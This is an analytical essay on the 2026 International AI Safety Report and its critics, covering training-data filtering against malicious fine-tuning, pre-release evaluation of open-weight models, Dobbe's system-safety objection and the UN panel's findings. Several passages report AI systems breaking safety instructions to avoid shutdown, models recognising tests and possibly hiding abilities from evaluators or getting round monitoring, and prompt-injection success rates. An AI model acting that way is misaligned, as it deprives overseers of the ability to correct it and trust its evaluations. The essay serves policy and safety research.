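Developers could avoid much of the problem if they could build safeguards that survive retraining. The most promising approach in the 2026 report is to remove harmful material from the data a model first learns from. Bengio and colleagues write that this can be ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than adding defences after training.

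The figure comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. Stephen Casper is also one of the Report's writers. The team trained several fairly small models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without documents about dangerous biology. They used a simple search for suspicious words to find these documents, which made up about 8% of the total in the main training stage. The filtered models performed as well as the others on unrelated subjects but much worse on dangerous biology.

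The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, but the models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. Defences added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. "Ten times" therefore refers to how much retraining a model withstands, not how safe it is.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this protection has limits. An attacker who can manage a hundred retraining steps can probably manage several thousand at little extra cost. Getting good data may be a greater obstacle, since the harmless substitute they used cost over $200,000 to make. Filtering also does not stop a model from using dangerous information it is given, for example through a web search. A further safeguard helped, but none of the defences withstood retraining combined with such information. Filtering is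 better at limiting what a model knows than how it behaves, and in other studies it did not reliably prevent toxic language.

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved the amount of some other biological material. Yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model knew about as much biology as a comparable OpenAI model without that reduction. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because halving the material is a much weaker measure than removing nearly all of it. But they show that a developer has to test the finished model to know whether its filter worked.

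### Evaluation before release

The 2026 report says it makes no policy recommendations, but it advises developers to evaluate the risks before they release weights. Bengio and colleagues want developers to use the existing methods for closed models and add tests that account for malicious fine-tuning. The gpt-oss study is an example of such a test. Bengio and colleagues also suggest that developers give auditors full access before release, or release a model to progressively larger groups, so that faults are found while the developer still controls the weights.

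The Report's advice does not specify what result should stop a release, or who should check the developer's conclusion. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) is stricter, recommending that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate its risks. A developer could follow the Report's advice by running the tests and releasing the model anyway, but that would not be enough to meet the stricter condition.

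The methods are still immature. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from August, lists tests for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining, among its research priorities. It also calls for stronger defences across society, because nobody can rely on prevention alone once the weights are public.

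## Where did the contributors disagree, and how do critics answer the Report?

Only one contributor put his name to a disagreement in the interim report of May 2024, and it concerned neither capability evaluations nor open-weight models. The Report describes wider disagreements without identifying who holds which view. Some contributors have also argued about openness in their own work, but that isn't evidence that they objected to anything in the Report.

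### The "Differing views" page

Bengio and the secretariat showed the Expert Advisory Panel a near-final draft of the interim report and offered to note any remaining disagreement. Of the 32 members, only the Irish nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, accepted the offer. He found the tone too negative. The writers say that the future of AI is not predetermined, but he feared that their language made the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken the report's influence on policymakers.

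Seoighe also asked for later editions to assess how generative AI affects information, education and democracy, and to cover regulation as well as technical solutions. He called it a significant omission that the report did not discuss human rights assessments, which would take place before a system is developed and deployed. This request has some relevance to evaluations, because a rights assessment examines whose rights a system might violate, which tests of a model's skill in biology or hacking cannot show. The 2026 report mentions such assessments only as one example in a table of methods and leaves most human rights questions to other bodies.

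The lack of other names on the page is weak evidence of agreement, because only panel members could have their views noted there. Writers and senior advisers could not, and they included several of the contributors best known for their work on open models: Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, who were writers of the interim report, and Arvind Narayanan, who was a senior adviser. The 2026 report's table of contents lists no page of differing views, so readers cannot tell whether any panel member objected to the final text.

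In a note at the end of the interim report, Bengio wrote that on many important questions the field was "far from having a consensus view". He said he had kept companies from commenting on the draft to avoid conflicts of interest, and he invited them to submit evidence for the next edition. The Report therefore expressed doubts about evaluations before companies had any say in the text, and those doubts grew stronger after companies joined the reviewers.

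### Disagreements without names

In the conclusion of the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues write that contributors differ on how quickly capabilities will improve, how severe the risks may become, and how adequate current safeguards and risk management will prove. However, they see "a high degree of convergence" on "core findings" and name three: AI is improving faster than many experts anticipated, there is much more evidence for several of the risks, and methods for managing the risks are improving but insufficient.

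These statements are compatible because the agreed findings describe the present and recent past, while the disagreements are mostly about the future. Someone who expects progress to stall and someone who expects it to speed up could both accept all three findings. The convergence is therefore modest, and the conclusion does not explain how the writers established it. In 2024 the contributors said they still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major". The newer wording sounds more united, but the contributors may not have changed their views.

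Bengio and colleagues think AI progress could plausibly slow or level off by 2030 for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Evidence published since then favours the faster paths. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) includes Epoch AI's estimate that its index of capabilities has risen by 15.3 points a year since April 2024, compared with 8.1 before. It also includes results from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by how long a human expert would need to do them. That length used to double every 6.6 months, but since October 2024 it has doubled every 4.6 months, which means it grows about sixfold in a year instead of about three and a half times.

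If progress is this fast, test results soon become a poor guide to what the best models can do. The effect on the risks of open weights is less clear. If other models soon overtake a released one, its release adds danger only for a short time. But each new release is also more capable, and defenders have less time to prepare for it. Someone who expects a plateau has less reason to worry, because evaluators would have time to improve their tests, and experience with existing models would be a better guide to later ones.

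The contributors also disagree about loss of control, the Report's term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In 2024 Bengio found that experts did not agree on how likely this was or when it might happen. In 2026 he and his colleagues wrote that current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. The United Nations panel adds that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. These results make it harder to dismiss loss of control as pure speculation, though they do not show that a model could escape human control in practice.

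A reader who thinks loss of control is implausible can treat a model's ability to recognise tests mainly as a source of measurement error. For a reader who takes the possibility seriously, the error is likely to be largest where it matters most, because a model that could evade human control could probably also hide this ability from its evaluators. An evaluator who worries only about misuse has to ask what a malicious person could do with a model whose weights are released, but if loss of control is possible, well-meaning users are a concern too. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, which could include an ability to get round monitoring.

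Optimists and pessimists about safeguards can cite the same data. A chart in the 2026 report shows how often attackers succeeded within ten attempts at prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads. The success rate fell for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained fairly high. Bengio and colleagues put more trust in several independent layers of protection, so that others can still hold if one fails.

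Someone who expects these layers to work can accept an imperfect test, because the test is only one of them. This reasoning applies best to closed models. With open weights, the remaining layers are mainly outside the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. A person can therefore be confident about safeguards on closed models and still worry about open ones without contradiction.

### What contributors have argued elsewhere about openness

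Sayash Kapoor and Bommasani helped to write the 2026 report, and Narayanan was again a senior adviser. In a 2024 paper on open foundation models, the three and their co-authors asked those who warn about open release to show that it adds risk. The best argument for this demand is that an alarming demonstration proves little if a search engine or an older model would have given the same help. Keeping the weights private would then deprive researchers and small companies of a useful tool without making anyone safer. The three do not assume that the evidence will always favour openness, since in the same paper they found considerable added harm from faked sexual images.

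Casper, who also worked on the 2026 report, has looked for ways to make open models less dangerous. If the data filtering he tested with O'Brien and others also works for larger models, developers will have an option between releasing a dangerous model and releasing nothing. Casper also led a 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor with black-box access can use a model but cannot examine its inner workings. The United Nations panel cites the paper when explaining that outsiders can check some methods of detecting dishonesty in closed models only if developers give trusted evaluators deeper access. Developers could give that access without publishing the weights, so the need for better audits is not in itself a reason for open release.

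Readers cannot simply infer Bengio's own position from the Report. Xinhua reported that when the UN panel published its findings, he said science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable, "either on its own or due to malicious users". He was speaking about AI in general and did not say that developers should keep weights private.

His remark and the 2024 paper, however, suggest different answers about who should have to prove their case. Someone who treats the lack of a guarantee as a reason for caution will want the developer to show that a release is safe. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect more evidence from those who want to restrict release. When there is no good study either way, the choice between these rules decides whether the model is released. The cautious rule makes most sense for a model that is clearly more capable than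 every existing open one.

### Dobbe's objection to the technical view of safety

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, makes a more basic criticism in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response he wrote a week after the 2025 report came out. He argues that safety is a property of the whole system in which people use a model, so a model cannot be safe or unsafe by itself. That system includes the model's operators, their training, the rules they follow and the organisation they work for. He takes this view from system safety, an engineering discipline that has studied accidents in software-based systems for decades, and particularly from the work of Nancy Leveson.

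According to Dobbe, the 2025 report confuses safety with reliability. A facial recognition program may work perfectly and still do grave harm if someone malicious uses it to marginalise a group of people, and improving the model would not solve that problem. Weather forecasts in aviation are sometimes wrong, but a better model is not essential because airlines keep flying safe by updating the forecasts with live measurements and training pilots for sudden changes.

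Dobbe sees the same confusion in the 2025 report's glossary. It defines a system as one or more models combined with components such as user interfaces or content filters, leaving out the people who use it, and defines safety mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs. He also objects to how the report discusses malfunctions that cause harm users did not intend. Once developers know about a fault, they can foresee the harm, and he thinks it is wrong to leave prevention to users who cannot realistically spot the fault.

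Dobbe proposes starting with where people will use the system. A hospital, for instance, would first decide what must never happen to a patient, then work out what this requires of its staff, its procedures and any AI model. He thinks a simpler system than general-purpose AI would be the logical choice in many safety-critical settings, and he calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron. He credits the 2025 report with recognising the need for system safety, but complains that its executive summary omits this.

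The 2026 report partly answers this criticism. Dobbe was one of its informal reviewers, and Shalaleh Rismani, who had written about hazard analysis with him, was one of its four core writers. Bengio and colleagues now say that understanding a system's risk in practice requires studying how different people use it and what happens as a result. The methods they list include field-testing, which evaluates a system in the environment where it operates, and system safety analysis, which looks for hazards that arise between the parts of a system, including the people.

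The section on societal resilience is closest to Dobbe's view. Bengio and colleagues write that risks emerge from a model's interactions with people, institutions and other technologies, as well as from the model itself. They group protective measures by whether the measures help society resist a shock, keep working during it, recover afterwards or adapt for the future. Against cyberattacks, for instance, an organisation can require a second proof of identity at login, isolate infected computers, restore data from offline backups and report the incident so that others can learn from it.

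One of their examples is Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work. An inspector who checked only the airports would have missed the problem. Dobbe thinks AI evaluators make the same kind of mistake when they check only the model.

The 2026 report does give some attention to the social setting, but part of Dobbe's criticism still applies. Field-testing and system safety analysis get one row each in a table of 14 methods, while the discussion that follows is about benchmarks, model evaluations and red-teaming. Bengio and colleagues also describe resilience as an extra layer of defence, whereas Dobbe wants designers to consider people and organisations from the start, not add them to a technical solution later. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that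 there is little concrete evidence that most of the resilience measures work against AI-related harm.

Dobbe's argument weakens claims about safety more than claims about capability. A model that can find and exploit software flaws keeps that skill wherever people use it, so a test that reveals the skill is informative. But Dobbe is right that passing such tests does not show that a model is safe. To call it safe, a developer would also need to know who will use the model, for what purpose and with what protections. The developer of an open-weight model cannot know this, because anyone can build the model into a system the developer has never heard of.

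His remedy is also of limited use for open-weight models. A hospital or public authority can choose a simpler system and control how its staff use it, but that does not stop a criminal from downloading a powerful model and misusing it. Protection against that threat still depends on finding dangerous capabilities before release and on defences outside the model.

### The UN panel on testing and open weights

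The United Nations panel reached similar conclusions to the 2026 report. It gives the same warnings about memorised answers, easy benchmarks and models that recognise when they are being tested, but is blunter about who controls the tests. Companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and government experts mainly receive the data that companies choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which are assessed independently, and concludes that assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill".

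The panel is also closer to Dobbe's position than the 2026 report is. Its members write that evaluators must assess the whole deployed system, including the model's tools, environment and users. They recommend tracking systems after release, but acknowledge that this is harder when people can download a model and use it out of the developer's sight.

The panel says developers are most able to prevent misuse of closed models, though this ability is "currently insufficient", and that they can do almost nothing to prevent misuse of open ones. Its members want this gap addressed as open models become capable enough to threaten national infrastructure. They also report that researchers consistently call for rigorous safety evaluation before publication.

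The panel gives more attention to countries that depend on foreign technology than the 2026 report does. With an open-weight model, a country can keep sensitive data at home, and the developer cannot cut off its access. Governments that fear losing a service therefore benefit from the fact that nobody can recall the weights, although this is a danger to those that fear misuse. The panel mentions crop forecasting and medical imaging as uses that open models have made possible in poorer countries. But it also warns that models more readily produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data, so a country adopting a model may need more than tests in English.

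This agreement is not independent confirmation, because at least five of the panel's 40 members have contributed to the Report: Bengio, Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. The panel also cites the 2026 report for some of its claims about testing and the difficulty of controlling open models. Its other members include two from the United States, which no longer nominates anyone to the Report's advisory panel. All members serve in a personal capacity, and their text represents a "broad consensus". No member has to endorse every point, so the public again learns little about who disagreed with what.
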